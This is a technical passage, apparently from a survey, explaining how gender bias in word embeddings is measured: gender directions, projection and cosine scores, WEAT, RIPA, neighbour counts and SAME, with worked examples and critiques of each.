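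The test is easy because it uses the words people think of first when asked for gendered words, and it checks only which side a word falls on. For ordinary occupations, different pairs from the same list often assign different genders to the same word. Zhang and colleagues add that nobody has explained why Bolukbasi and colleagues chose these ten pairs. Three of the pairs are forms of the same pronouns, so the list provides fewer than ten independent measurements.

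### The first principal component

To combine the pairs, Bolukbasi and colleagues take the midpoint of each pair and subtract it from both words. This removes what the two words share, such as the fact that "mother" and "father" are both parents. What remains of each pair is two opposite vectors, each half as long as the difference between the words. They then compute the first principal component, which is the direction along which these vectors spread out most. For pairs (*x*, *y*), it is the vector *g* of length one that maximises

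$$\sum_{i} \bigl(g \cdot (x_i - y_i)\bigr)^2$$

If "woman" is (5, 2) and "man" is (3, 3), their difference is (2, −1). The first component of this difference and the (1, −1) from "she" and "he" is about (0.85, −0.53), and it accounts for 98% of their total squared length. Averaging the two differences and scaling the result to length one gives almost the same direction, (0.83, −0.55). The first component is slightly closer to the woman–man difference because that difference is longer and squaring the lengths gives it more weight.

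Squaring also discards the sign, so a difference pointing from female to male counts as much as one pointing from male to female. The researcher has to decide afterwards which end of the component is female.

The midpoint step prevents an easy mistake with standard software, which subtracts the average of the input vectors before looking for components. If the inputs are ten differences that all run from male to female, their average is roughly the gender direction, and the software removes it. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' construction, the two halves of each pair cancel, so the average is already zero. Vargas and Cotterell (2020) prove this in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* and confirm that the construction is a principal component analysis.

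For the ten gender pairs in the Google News embedding, the first component explains most of the variance, which here is the total squared length of the difference vectors after each is scaled to length one. The second component explains far less. Chance alone produces some decline from one component to the next, so Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the calculation with ten random vectors in 300 dimensions and averaged over 1,000 draws. The variance explained by each random component declined slowly and evenly, and was fairly close to the 10% that each would explain if the ten vectors were exactly perpendicular. They hypothesise from this contrast that the first component captures gender.

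### Why the differences are not parallel

The ten difference vectors do not all point in the same direction, as they would if the words in each pair differed only in gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. First, the words in a pair can have different connotations. For example, "babysit" is closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather" by a wider margin than for other gender pairs. Second, a word may have a meaning that its partner lacks, as when a law "grandfathers" an old regulation. Third, any corpus is a finite sample, so the word counts contain random error.

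Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured how parallel such differences are in the Google News embedding. For each of 40 relations, with up to 50 word pairs each, they calculated the cosine between every two differences. The average was 0.295 for grammatical endings, such as singular and plural; 0.198 for encyclopedic relations, such as countries and their capitals; 0.031 for relations such as synonyms and antonyms; and 0.000 for pairs of random words. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) reports lower averages, of at most 0.11.

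These low cosines mean that the difference vectors point in different directions, which helps to explain why analogy queries need the input-exclusion rule. When all word vectors have length one and the man-to-woman and king-to-queen differences are equally long, "queen" can outscore "king" in "man is to king as woman is to X" only if the cosine between those differences is above 0.5. Fournier and colleagues reject another explanation, that adding a difference vector moves the query too short a distance, because the differences are on average about as long as the word vectors.

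Gender pairs seem to be more parallel than most. If ten differences all had the same cosine *c* with one another, the first component would explain a share of (1 + 9*c*)/10 of the variance. For that share to be more than half, *c* would have to be above 0.44. This is only a rough guide because the real cosines are not all equal, but it suggests that they are far above those of random pairs and far below 1.

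A direction also fits the pairs that produced it better than it fits others. Fournier and colleagues show that the average of *N* differences, each scaled to length one, has a mean cosine with those same differences of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\bar{c}}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is their mean cosine with one another. Ten unrelated differences, with $\bar{c} = 0$, still give 0.32. If $\bar{c}$ is 0.44, the formula gives about 0.71, but an eleventh pair that is just as similar to the other ten would have a cosine of only about 0.63 with the average. Researchers who want to know how well a direction represents gender should therefore test it on pairs that they did not use to build it.

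### Do the words need to be in pairs?

Word pairs can also share a direction without any consistent relation between the two words in each pair. Country names occupy one region of an embedding and capital cities another, so the vector from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction, even from France to Beijing. Fournier and colleagues shuffled the pairs within each relation and found that the mean cosines fell but stayed above zero. For encyclopedic relations, the mean fell only from 0.198 to 0.170. When they matched words from two unrelated categories, the differences were sometimes more parallel than those of real pairs.

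*The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) describes a similar test for gender in a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia. Ten proper gender pairs had one dominant component, but ten pairs with only one gendered word each also showed a marked, though less drastic, drop after the first component. Words of one kind can produce a dominant component by themselves, so comparing gender pairs with random vectors is too lenient a test.

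First names are a useful case because no name has a natural opposite. In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, Dev and Phillips (2019) randomly paired ten common male names with ten common female names. The components followed much the same pattern as those of ordinary gender pairs. They then dropped the pairing, subtracted the average male name from the average female name, and compared the result with the first component from ordinary pairs such as "she" and "he". The cosine was 0.809, an angle of 36 degrees. In 300 dimensions, two unrelated directions would almost always have a cosine between about -0.2 and 0.2, so these two directions are clearly related, though not interchangeable. Dev and Phillips note that names also carry associations with race, nationality and age.

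### Average, first component or span

The average difference is the easiest of these directions to interpret. It equals the average female vector minus the average male vector, so it does not depend on how the words are paired. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) uses it in its own bias score. The first component gives more influence to long differences and to groups of pairs whose differences point in similar directions, which is useful if the similarity reflects gender and harmful if it reflects something else.

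A third option is to keep the whole span of the differences, which is every direction that adding and subtracting them can produce. Ten pairs give up to ten dimensions. The proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that removal works requires the full span and covers only the pairs in the set. Removing "woman" minus "man" from a word's vector, for example, does not ensure that the word is neutral between "policewoman" and "policeman". For measurement, Ethayarajh and colleagues use the first component, because only a position on a single line has a sign that indicates female or male. The span also includes everything else that separates the words of a pair, such as the legal sense of "grandfather" if the set includes a pair with that word.

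Some methods estimate a direction without starting from differences. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities* fits a boundary that separates the words on one side of a relation from those on the other by the widest possible margin, and uses the direction perpendicular to it. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space* (2024) combines word pairs with human ratings because both sources are noisy.

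### When the first component points the wrong way

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, prove that the first component can miss the difference between two groups entirely. One version of their example has two pairs:

| | Group A | Group C | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (−1, 2) | (1, −2) | (−2, 4) |
| Pair 2 | (−1, −2) | (1, 2) | (−2, −4) |

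Both pairs already have their midpoint at zero. The squared first entries of the four vectors add up to 4 and the squared second entries to 16, so the first component is (0, 1) and explains 80% of the variance. But the average difference between group A and group C is (−2, 0), which is at right angles to the first component.

A word with the vector (0, 1) has cosines of 0.89 and −0.89 with the two words in group A, and the same cosines with the two words in group C. It is neutral between the groups on average, but it lies exactly along the first component, so it is maximally biased according to a score based on that component. A word at (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.45 with both words in group C and −0.45 with both words in group A, but it is perfectly neutral according to the same score.

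The first half of the example depends on what "neutral" means. Schröder and colleagues define it by the average cosine with each group, and (0, 1) meets that definition only because two strong associations cancel. It is much closer to A in the first pair and much closer to C in the second, so someone who requires neutrality towards every pair would call it biased. When the words in the pairs have equal lengths, as here, a word is neutral by the group definition exactly when it is at right angles to the average difference. A score based on any other direction will therefore be wrong for some words by that definition. The second half of the example is stronger, because (1, 0) leans towards C in both pairs and so is biased under either definition, yet the first component misses it.

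The first component can be at right angles to the plain average only if some of the differences point in conflicting directions. The two differences in the example have a cosine of −0.6, but the first component does not reflect this conflict because it ignores sign. If all the differences had positive cosines with one another, the first component would be a weighted average of them with positive weights, and it could not be at right angles to their plain average. Gender pairs in the Google News embedding are probably closer to this favourable case, but the same may not be true of a new list or embedding.

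A milder version of the problem occurs in practice. Schröder and colleagues took 25 gender pairs in BERT and found that most of the differences had little in common. The first component mainly reflected two pairs that were unlike the rest, and removing those two made it represent the other 23 better. They recommend comparing every pair's difference with the others and with the component before using it, which takes minutes.

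### One dimension, several or a curve

*The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* concludes from its comparisons that there is roughly one important gender direction, and that the remaining components look no different from random ones. But two components stood out when Dev and Phillips trained an embedding on a version of Wikipedia in which they had swapped the words of 75 gender pairs, so that "he was a doctor" became "she was a doctor". They think the swap changes the explicit gender words but leaves subtler signs of gender in place. Schröder and colleagues regard weak agreement between pairs as a sign that one dimension may be too few.

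All these methods assume that gender lies along straight lines. Vargas and Cotterell see no reason to expect this of something as complicated as gender bias, so they tested the assumption with kernels. A kernel in effect maps the word vectors into a space with many more dimensions, where a straight direction can correspond to a curve in the original embedding. They found the principal components in that larger space, removed the gender component, and compared the result with that of linear removal.

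The nonlinear versions did no better than the ordinary method. In one test, Vargas and Cotterell trained a classifier to tell apart words that had originally leaned male or female. In the Google News embedding, its accuracy was 97.4% before any removal, 70.2% after ordinary removal and between 71.5% and 72.0% after removal with three different kernels. In a GloVe embedding, two of the kernels matched the ordinary method, but the third was much worse, with the classifier still 91.4% accurate after removal.

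Vargas and Cotterell take this as support for treating gender as linear, but the evidence is limited. They labelled words as male or female by their cosine with "he" minus "she", which is itself a linear direction, so the test could hardly detect gender associations that this direction misses. An accuracy of 70%, where guessing would give 50%, also means that both methods left a good deal of gender information behind. Vargas and Cotterell acknowledge that a better non-linear method may exist. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) cites their negative result and proposes a different non-linear method, partly because other researchers had questioned whether the procedure they extended was effective.

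## Scoring a word: projections, cosines and neighbours

Once a researcher has a gender direction, the simplest way to score a word is to measure how far its vector extends along that direction. If *g* is the gender direction, scaled to length one and pointing from male to female, the projection score of a word *w* is

$$w \cdot g$$

A positive score means female and a negative one male. A score of zero means the word's vector is at right angles to the gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues first scale every word vector to length one, so their score is the cosine between the word and the direction and runs from −1 to 1. When they projected occupations onto the line from "he" to "she", "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" scored as the most female and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" as the most male.

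Other formulas use the same vectors but treat their lengths differently, compare groups of words or count neighbours. Some of these choices only change the scale of the scores, while others can change a word's score from female to male.

### DirectBias

To sum up an embedding in one number, Bolukbasi and colleagues average the projection scores of a set *N* of words that ought to be neutral, ignoring the signs:

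$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{w \in N} |\cos(w, g)|^c$$

If the cosines kept their signs, a male-leaning "captain" would cancel out a female-leaning "nurse". The exponent *c* sets how strict the measure is. For three words with cosines of 0.3, −0.1 and 0, the average is 0.13 with *c* = 1. With *c* = 2 it is 0.03, nearly all of it due to the first word. With *c* = 0 every word with any gender component counts as 1, so the average is 0.67. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest *c* = 0 for cases like their imagined search engine, where even a slight preference for John's page over Mary's would be unacceptable. In an ordinary embedding, *c* = 0 is uninformative because practically every word has some gender component and the result is close to 1.

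For 327 occupations in the Google News embedding, DirectBias with *c* = 1 is 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues take this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component, but the figure is hard to judge without a baseline. A vector pointing in a random direction in 300 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{300\,\pi}} \approx 0.046$$

with any fixed direction, so the occupations score about 1.7 times what chance alone would give. Even this baseline is rough, since word vectors do not spread evenly in all directions. A better one would be the average for ordinary nouns that have nothing to do with people.

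### Differences between cosines

The cosine-difference score needs no gender direction. If *A* is a set of female words and *B* a set of male words, it is

$$s(w, A, B) = \overline{\cos}(w, A) - \overline{\cos}(w, B)$$

where the bar marks the average cosine between *w* and the words in a set.

With a single gender pair and vectors of length one, this is the projection score in another form:

$$\cos(w, \text{she}) - \cos(w, \text{he}) = w \cdot (\text{she} - \text{he}) = \|\text{she} - \text{he}\| \; (w \cdot g)$$

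The factor ‖she − he‖ is the same for every target word, so the two scores always give a word the same gender and rank words in the same order. In the invented example from the first section, "nurse" had a cosine difference of 0.11. Its projection score is 0.38, and the scaled vectors for "she" and "he" are 0.28 apart, which gives 0.38 × 0.28 ≈ 0.11. For this reason, *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* treats the two scores as one measure.

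Much the same is true when there are several gender words on each side. In 2021, Schröder and colleagues rewrote the score as

$$s(w, A, B) = \|d\| \cos(w, d)$$

where *d* is the average of the female vectors minus the average of the male ones, after scaling each to length one. A researcher who computes cosine differences is therefore projecting words onto the average difference, whether or not they think of it as a direction. Their results can still differ in order from projections onto the first principal component, because that is a different direction.

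### WEAT

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues distrusted scores for single words, so their test, WEAT, compares two equally large groups of target words, *X* and *Y*. Its effect size is

$$\frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

The numerator is the difference between the groups' average scores, and the denominator is the standard deviation of scores across all the target words.

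Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak give a worked example in which the gender words are the targets and *A* and *B* are lists of stereotypically male and female words. "He" has cosines of 0.6 and 0.7 with the two words in *A* and 0.2 and 0.1 with the two in *B*, so its score is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. "Man" scores 0.3, "woman" −0.6 and "she" −0.3. The average score is 0.4 for "he" and "man" and −0.45 for "she" and "woman". The effect size is the difference between these averages divided by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.85/0.44, or about 1.9.

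The largest possible effect size is 2. For two groups of equal size, the effect size is exactly twice the correlation between a word's score and its group, and a correlation cannot exceed 1.

To check whether a difference could be due to chance, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use a permutation test. They pool the target words, split them into two equal groups in every possible way, and find the share of splits that give a larger difference than the real one. This share is the p-value. The four words in the example can be split in six ways, none of which gives a larger difference than the real split, so the p-value is zero. This overstates the evidence, because the real split is itself one of the six. Counting it gives a p-value of 1/6, or about 0.17, which is not significant by the usual standards. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns that a large effect size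 does not guarantee statistical significance, and this example shows one reason why. With eight words in each group there are 12,870 splits, enough for a small p-value to be meaningful.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran three gender tests on a GloVe embedding, using eight words in each list. The last column gives the effect size for people who took the corresponding Implicit Association Test:

| Association tested | Effect size in the embedding | p-value | Effect size in people |
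|---|---|---|---|
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.81 | below 0.001 | 0.72 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with arts | 1.06 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Male words with science, female words with arts | 1.24 | 0.01 | 1.47 |

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues caution that the two columns of effect sizes are not comparable, because the "subjects" of their test are words. The human effect sizes depend on how much people differ from one another, and an embedding does not show that variation because it pools the writing of many people. The effect sizes therefore do not show that the embedding associates women with family more than twice as strongly as people do.

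WEAT is still used. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) applies it to BERT and averages the effect size over the model's layers. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), which covers European languages, adds the permutation test because a large effect size could be an artefact of how the vectors are distributed.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object that both the effect size and the permutation test are calculated from averages. A word's score may be the average of eight similar cosines or eight very different ones, and the formulas give the same result either way. As an example, they drew random cosines for 16 imaginary words, with no real difference between the groups, and picked out a sample with an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value. When they compared the groups using the individual cosines with list *A* instead of the averages, the groups differed by somewhere between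 0.005 and 0.061, and the p-value was more than ten times higher. For list *B* they found no significant difference.

They deliberately chose an unusual sample, so the example does not show that the permutation test often gives false alarms. If the target words are interchangeable, about 5% of samples should have a p-value below 0.05, as with any sound test. The example is better evidence that an effect size that sounds large can accompany a difference of a few hundredths in the cosines. The permutation test also treats the words in *A* and *B* as fixed, so a low p-value does not guarantee that other words for the same ideas would produce the same result.

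Very short lists make matters worse. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that with one word in each list the effect size is always 2 or −2. If the two target words have scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, the standard deviation is half the distance between them, so

$$\frac{s_1 - s_2}{|s_1 - s_2|/2} = \pm 2$$

however small the difference is. They used this to make "door" seem more male or more female than "curtain" at will.

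### RIPA and the length of vectors

All the scores so far ignore the length of word vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this is a mistake, and propose the relational inner product association (RIPA), a projection score that leaves the vectors at the lengths they had after training. For a female word *x* and a male word *y* it is

$$\text{RIPA}(w) = \frac{w \cdot (x - y)}{\|x - y\|}$$

With several pairs, the first principal component of their differences replaces the single difference. The score ranges from −‖*w*‖ to ‖*w*‖, so a longer vector can have a higher score.

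Length can decide which gender a word appears to have. Let "she" be (2, 0), "he" be (1, 1) and the target word be (1.1, 0.9). The target's inner products are 2.2 with "she" and 2.0 with "he", and the two gender words are √2 apart, so

$$\text{RIPA} = \frac{2.2 - 2.0}{\sqrt{2}} \approx +0.14$$

which is female. Its cosines are 0.77 with "she" and 0.995 with "he", so the cosine-difference score is about −0.22, which is male.

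This reversal comes from scaling the gender words to length one. Scaling shortens "she" more than "he", which turns the difference between them by 22.5 degrees, from (1, −1) to (0.29, −0.71). The two scores therefore assign opposite genders to any word whose vector lies between their boundaries. Scaling the target word does not contribute to the reversal, because dividing a score by a positive number cannot change its sign.

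#### The equal-frequency condition

Ethayarajh and colleagues connect this to how common the gender words are. Suppose that a target word has the same inner product, *m*, with *x* and *y*. Its RIPA is then zero, but its cosine-difference score is

$$\frac{m}{\|w\|} \left( \frac{1}{\|x\|} - \frac{1}{\|y\|} \right)$$

and this is zero only if *x* and *y* are equally long. (It is also zero when *m* is zero, an exception that their proposition leaves out.) Earlier theoretical and empirical work had found that the squared length of a word vector depends linearly on the logarithm of the word's frequency. Equal length therefore requires equal frequency. If "he" is more common than "she" in the corpus, a word with no preference for either can still get a non-zero cosine-difference score.

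Even a small error can matter. If a word has the same inner product with "he" and "she", but the vector for "she" is 10% longer, a cosine of 0.30 with "he" corresponds to 0.27 with "she". The difference of about 0.03 is half the standard deviation of such scores across the vocabulary of the Google News embedding. Ethayarajh and colleagues think the problem often goes unnoticed with gender, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" are about equally frequent in most corpora. They expect more trouble with looser categories such as pleasant and unpleasant words.

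The proof assumes perfect reconstruction, meaning that the inner products of word vectors and neighbour vectors exactly reproduce the table of co-occurrence statistics. It also assumes that each word's neighbour vector is its word vector multiplied by a constant that is the same for all words. Equal inner products with "she" and "he" mean that a word has equal statistics with both only if these two assumptions hold. Real embeddings meet the first assumption only approximately, and the proof, like Levy and Goldberg's, may not cover the Google News embedding.

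Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT "systematically overestimates bias". Their proof supports only the weaker claim that cosine-based scores can be wrong when the gender words differ in frequency. The error can hide an association as well as exaggerate one. In the example above, the word (0.92, 0.38) has equal cosines with "she" and "he", so its cosine-difference score is zero, but its RIPA is +0.38.

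#### What RIPA measures in the corpus

The case for RIPA is that it has a definite meaning in terms of the text. Under the same two assumptions, and for skip-gram with negative sampling,

$$\text{RIPA}(w) = \frac{1}{\lambda\,\|x - y\|} \, \log \frac{p(w \mid x)}{p(w \mid y)}$$

where λ (lambda) is the constant that turns word vectors into neighbour vectors, and *p*(*w* | *x*) is the probability of finding *w* near *x*. If "nurse" is four times as likely to occur near "she" as near "he", λ is 1 and the vectors for "she" and "he" are 2 apart, its RIPA is log 4 divided by 2, or 0.69. The frequencies of "she" and "he" do not distort the result, because the formula compares probabilities instead of counts. For GloVe the formula has two extra terms, the corrections that the program learns for each word, and reduces to this one if those corrections equal the logarithms of the words' counts.

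Two words that rarely occur together have vectors that are far apart. Dividing by the distance between them also prevents a badly matched pair from producing large scores merely because its words are unrelated.

Ethayarajh and colleagues used the formula to compare an embedding with its own corpus. They trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia, calculated each word's RIPA over ten gender pairs, and then worked out from the co-occurrence counts what it would have been under perfect reconstruction. These are the average strengths of association, ignoring whether they are male or female:

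| Words | Expected from the corpus | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 164 words gendered by definition | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 68 words with gender stereotypes | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 other words | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The female association of "nurse" rose from 0.19 to 1.05, while that of "doctor", also slightly female in this corpus, fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that skip-gram amplifies the gender of words that are already gendered and has little effect on most of the vocabulary. They attribute this to second-order similarity. "King" and "man" appear near so many of the same words that their vectors end up closer than their direct co-occurrence would justify.

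The same figures are also evidence against the formula. If reconstruction were perfect, the two columns would be equal. They are nearly equal for ordinary words, but for "nurse" the embedding's value is more than five times the expected one. Ethayarajh and colleagues had to estimate λ and one other constant, but an error in the overall scale would not explain this gap, because it would have affected the 200 ordinary words as well. The link between RIPA and the text therefore seems weakest for the words that people most want to measure.

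#### Objections to RIPA

RIPA has no significance test. Whether an association is spurious depends on how often the target word occurs near each gender word, because the reconstruction error varies more for rare combinations. The finished vectors do not contain those counts. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the lack of a test as honest, and call WEAT's notion of significance "disingenuous" because it ignores the counts. However, someone who has only the vectors cannot tell a RIPA of 0.1 from noise.

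They also argue that the choice of gender pair hardly matters, so "king" and "queen" would work as well as "man" and "woman". This is true if the pairs have roughly the same difference vector, but the difference vectors of real gender pairs are only partly similar.

In 2021, Schröder and colleagues raised a different objection. They point out that Ethayarajh and colleagues define bias by what is in the corpus, and that nobody knows whether the information in a vector's length affects the fairness of the systems that use it. Programs that group or compare documents often use cosines directly, in which case an association that appears only in inner products doesn't affect them. Schröder and colleagues also prefer vectors of length one when averaging over many target words, because otherwise the words with long vectors dominate the average.

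Which argument applies depends on what the score is for. A researcher using an embedding to study a corpus has good reason to want a score tied to co-occurrence, while one predicting how a cosine-based search engine will behave should measure cosines.

### Counting neighbours

The neighbour score ignores a word's own position along the gender direction and looks at the company it keeps. Researchers designed it to detect gender associations that the removal procedure leaves behind. The program finds the 100 words nearest to the target word in a list of neutral words, and classifies each of them as female-leaning or male-leaning by its projection score. The score is

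$$\frac{\text{number of female-leaning neighbours} - \text{number of male-leaning neighbours}}{100}$$

and it runs from −1 to 1. (Some researchers subtract the other way round, which reverses the sign.) A word with 65 female-leaning neighbours and 35 male-leaning ones scores 0.30.

The neighbour score counts every neighbour equally, however slight its leaning. A word whose 100 nearest neighbours all have projection scores of 0.001 gets the maximum score of 1, as does a word whose neighbours all have scores of 0.3. Any error in the gender direction also affects the neighbour score, because the direction is used to classify the neighbours. Averaging over 100 words reduces errors that vary randomly from word to word, but it doesn't correct for a direction that represents something other than gender.

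The scores that Zhang and colleagues calculated for frequent words in the Google News embedding show how different the scales are:

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Projection or cosine difference | −0.001 | 0.053 |
| RIPA | 0.024 | 0.239 |
| Neighbour score | −0.038 | 0.431 |

A value 0.1 above the mean is unusual for the cosine-difference score, where it is almost two standard deviations. It is ordinary for RIPA, where it is less than half a standard deviation, and for the neighbour score, where it is about a quarter. The neighbour score's standard deviation of 0.431 also means that lopsided neighbourhoods are common, since a score of that size corresponds to about 72 neighbours of one gender and 28 of the other. How far the formulas agree on particular words has to be measured separately.

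### Comparability and trustworthiness

Schröder and colleagues proposed two requirements for any score that researchers use to compare amounts of bias. The first is *comparability*. The highest and lowest values that a score can reach should not depend on the gender words, because different embeddings place those words differently. The second is *trustworthiness*. A score should indicate no bias only if every target word is equally similar, by average cosine, to the female and the male words. Here is how the scores fare, according to their proofs:

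| Score | Comparable | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine difference for one word | no | yes |
| WEAT effect size | yes | no |
| DirectBias | yes | no |

The cosine-difference score is trustworthy by definition, since it is zero exactly when the two average similarities are equal. It is not comparable across different sets of gender words, because its maximum is ‖*d*‖, the length of the average difference between the gender words. In the Google News embedding, the maximum is 0.88 for "she" and "he" but only 0.68 for "woman" and "man", whose vectors are closer together. A score of 0.1 is therefore a larger share of the maximum for "woman" and "man".

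To show how much this matters in practice, Schröder and colleagues (2024) calculated the average difference between 25 female and 25 male words in ten language models. The results range from 0.198 for a small version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to 5.206 for XLNet. The XLNet figure cannot be a maximum of the cosine-difference score, because cosines lie between −1 and 1 and two average cosines can therefore differ by at most 2. The calculation must have used vectors that were not scaled to length one, at least for XLNet. The table therefore exaggerates the problem, though the proof behind it is still valid.

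#### Where the effect size goes wrong

WEAT's effect size lies between −2 and 2 in every embedding, so it meets the first requirement, but it is a poor guide to the amount of bias. If two words score 0.001 and two others −0.001, the effect size is 2, the maximum. If the first two score 0.3 and 0.1 and the others −0.1 and −0.3, the effect size is only 1.8, even though every word's association is at least a hundred times as strong. This happens because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores, so the effect size reflects only how well the scores separate the two groups of words.

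Making a word more stereotyped can lower the effect size. If both words in one group score 0.1 and both words in the other score −0.1, the effect size is 2. If one of the words at −0.1 moves to −0.5, the effect size drops to 1.6, because the spread of the scores grows faster than the difference between the groups.

Schröder and colleagues observed something similar with job titles in DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. In one selection of jobs, the scores of stereotypically male and female jobs were clearly separate. In a larger selection, the two groups overlapped slightly, yet the effect size was higher.

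An example in their 2021 paper is less convincing. In BERT, they compared "footballer" and "bishop" with "hairdresser" and "sociologist" and found an effect size of 1.73. When they replaced "sociologist" with "nurse", which they describe as more strongly stereotyped, the effect size was −0.09. Either the figure or the description of the words must be wrong, because moving one of the female jobs further to the female side can only widen the gap between the two averages. The effect size might shrink, but it could not become negative.

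The effect size fails the second requirement because biases can cancel. If one word in each group scores 0.3 and the other −0.1, the averages are equal and the effect size is zero, though all four words are biased. It is also zero if both groups lean male equally on average. If every word has the same score, the standard deviation is zero and the effect size is undefined.

Whether this is a fault depends on what researchers use WEAT for. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues designed it to test whether one group of words is more male than another, and zero is the right answer when the groups do not differ. It becomes a problem when others use a low effect size as evidence that an embedding is fair or that a removal procedure has worked. Schröder and colleagues accept a high effect size with a low p-value as evidence of a stereotype, but regard a low effect size as close to meaningless.

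#### DirectBias and average distances

DirectBias lies between 0 and 1 for any choice of gender words. It fails the second requirement because it relies on the first principal component, which can miss the difference between the female and male words.

Schröder and colleagues describe fixed limits as only a necessary condition for comparability. Chance would produce an average absolute cosine of about 0.11 in an embedding with 50 dimensions, compared with 0.046 in one with 300. The 0.08 for occupations in the Google News embedding would therefore be below the chance average in a 50-dimensional embedding.

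Manzini and colleagues checked their removal procedure using the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine), which meets neither requirement. It does not compare one social group with another, so it can change just because all the vectors lie closer together. For religion in their Reddit embedding it was 0.859, which they treated as a sign of bias because unrelated words should be at a distance of about 1. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak added control lists of neutral words and found that many of these were at least that close to the religious words.

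#### Which definition of neutral?

Schröder and colleagues do not include RIPA in their table, but it fails their second requirement. The word (0.92, 0.38) has equal cosines but a RIPA of +0.38, and a word with equal inner products has a RIPA of zero but unequal cosines. The cosine-difference score fails the corresponding test of Ethayarajh and colleagues in the same way. Each group has proved the other's preferred score wrong, but only under its own definition of a neutral word, so the proofs do not establish which definition is right.

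### SAME

In 2021, Schröder and colleagues proposed a score of their own, called SAME (Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings). For a single word they divide the cosine-difference score by its maximum:

$$\text{SAME}(w) = \frac{s(w, A, B)}{\|d\|} = \cos(w, d)$$

This score always lies between −1 and 1. For a set of target words, SAME averages the absolute values. This makes it equivalent to DirectBias with *c* = 1, except that the average difference replaces the first component, and that change is enough to meet both requirements.

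They add two scores to describe how a set of words is biased. *Skew* is the average of the signed scores, and *stereotype* is their standard deviation. Four words at 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 have a SAME of 0.2, a skew of 0 and a stereotype score of 0.22. Four words that all score 0.2 also have a SAME of 0.2, but their skew is 0.2 and their stereotype score is 0. WEAT would be undefined in the second case, so the new scores give information that WEAT can't. SAME can also handle more than two groups, by measuring each group's difference from a default group chosen by the researcher.

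To test the scores against a known answer, Schröder and colleagues trained BERT further on sentences that paired 258 occupations with male or female pronouns in controlled proportions. They varied the proportions to produce 330 models, and analysed only those that reproduced the proportions when filling in missing pronouns, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.7.

On average, SAME explained about 40% of the variation in the proportions. The plain cosine-difference score did equally well because, within one model, the two scores differ only by a constant. Results varied widely between models, and Schröder and colleagues suspect that some models store the association in a form that cosines cannot detect. They acknowledge that no cosine-based score fully captured the biases they had put in.

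DirectBias explained only about 10% of the variance. Schröder and colleagues attribute this to the first component. The two directions were 10.9 degrees apart on average in models where DirectBias did about as well as SAME, and 17.6 degrees apart in models where it did much worse. This supports their explanation, but DirectBias was also at a disadvantage in the comparison because it has no sign. If two normally distributed quantities centred on zero have an R² of 0.4, taking absolute values of both reduces it to about 0.13. The missing sign could therefore account for much of the gap.

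SAME also changed less than WEAT when half the occupations were dropped at random, by an average of 0.16% of its range compared with 4% for WEAT. Part of this difference comes from expressing the change as a percentage of each score's range, since WEAT values often spread across much of their range while average cosines stay close to zero.

The second requirement, that a score be zero only when every word is exactly neutral, means that no real embedding will score zero, because noise gives every vector some component along any direction. With 300 dimensions, SAME would be about 0.046 for vectors that point in random directions, so a researcher needs to know the score for words unrelated to gender before interpreting a value of 0.05.

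## How the choice of word lists changes the result

Every gender score needs words to represent the two genders, and many researchers copy theirs from earlier papers. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on those words by scoring 320 occupations in the Google News embedding with each of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten gender pairs in turn. They reason that if a score captures a stereotype about surgeons, it should usually be about the same with "she" and "he" as with "woman" and "man".

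### Agreement between gender pairs

They treated each gender pair like a person who labels every occupation "male" or "female" according to the sign of its score. To measure how well the ten sets of labels agree, they used Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the average rate at which two gender pairs give an occupation the same label, and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement is no better than chance.

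| Score | Kappa across ten pairs | Changes of pair that move a score by more than one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine difference | 0.45 | 69% |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 66% |
| Neighbour score | 0.29 | 71% |

If about half of the labels are male, chance agreement is about 50%. A kappa of 0.45 then means two gender pairs give an occupation the same label a little over 72% of the time, and a kappa of 0.29 means they do so just under 65% of the time. For example, RIPA labels "surgeon" as male with the pair "she" and "he" but as female with "woman" and "man".

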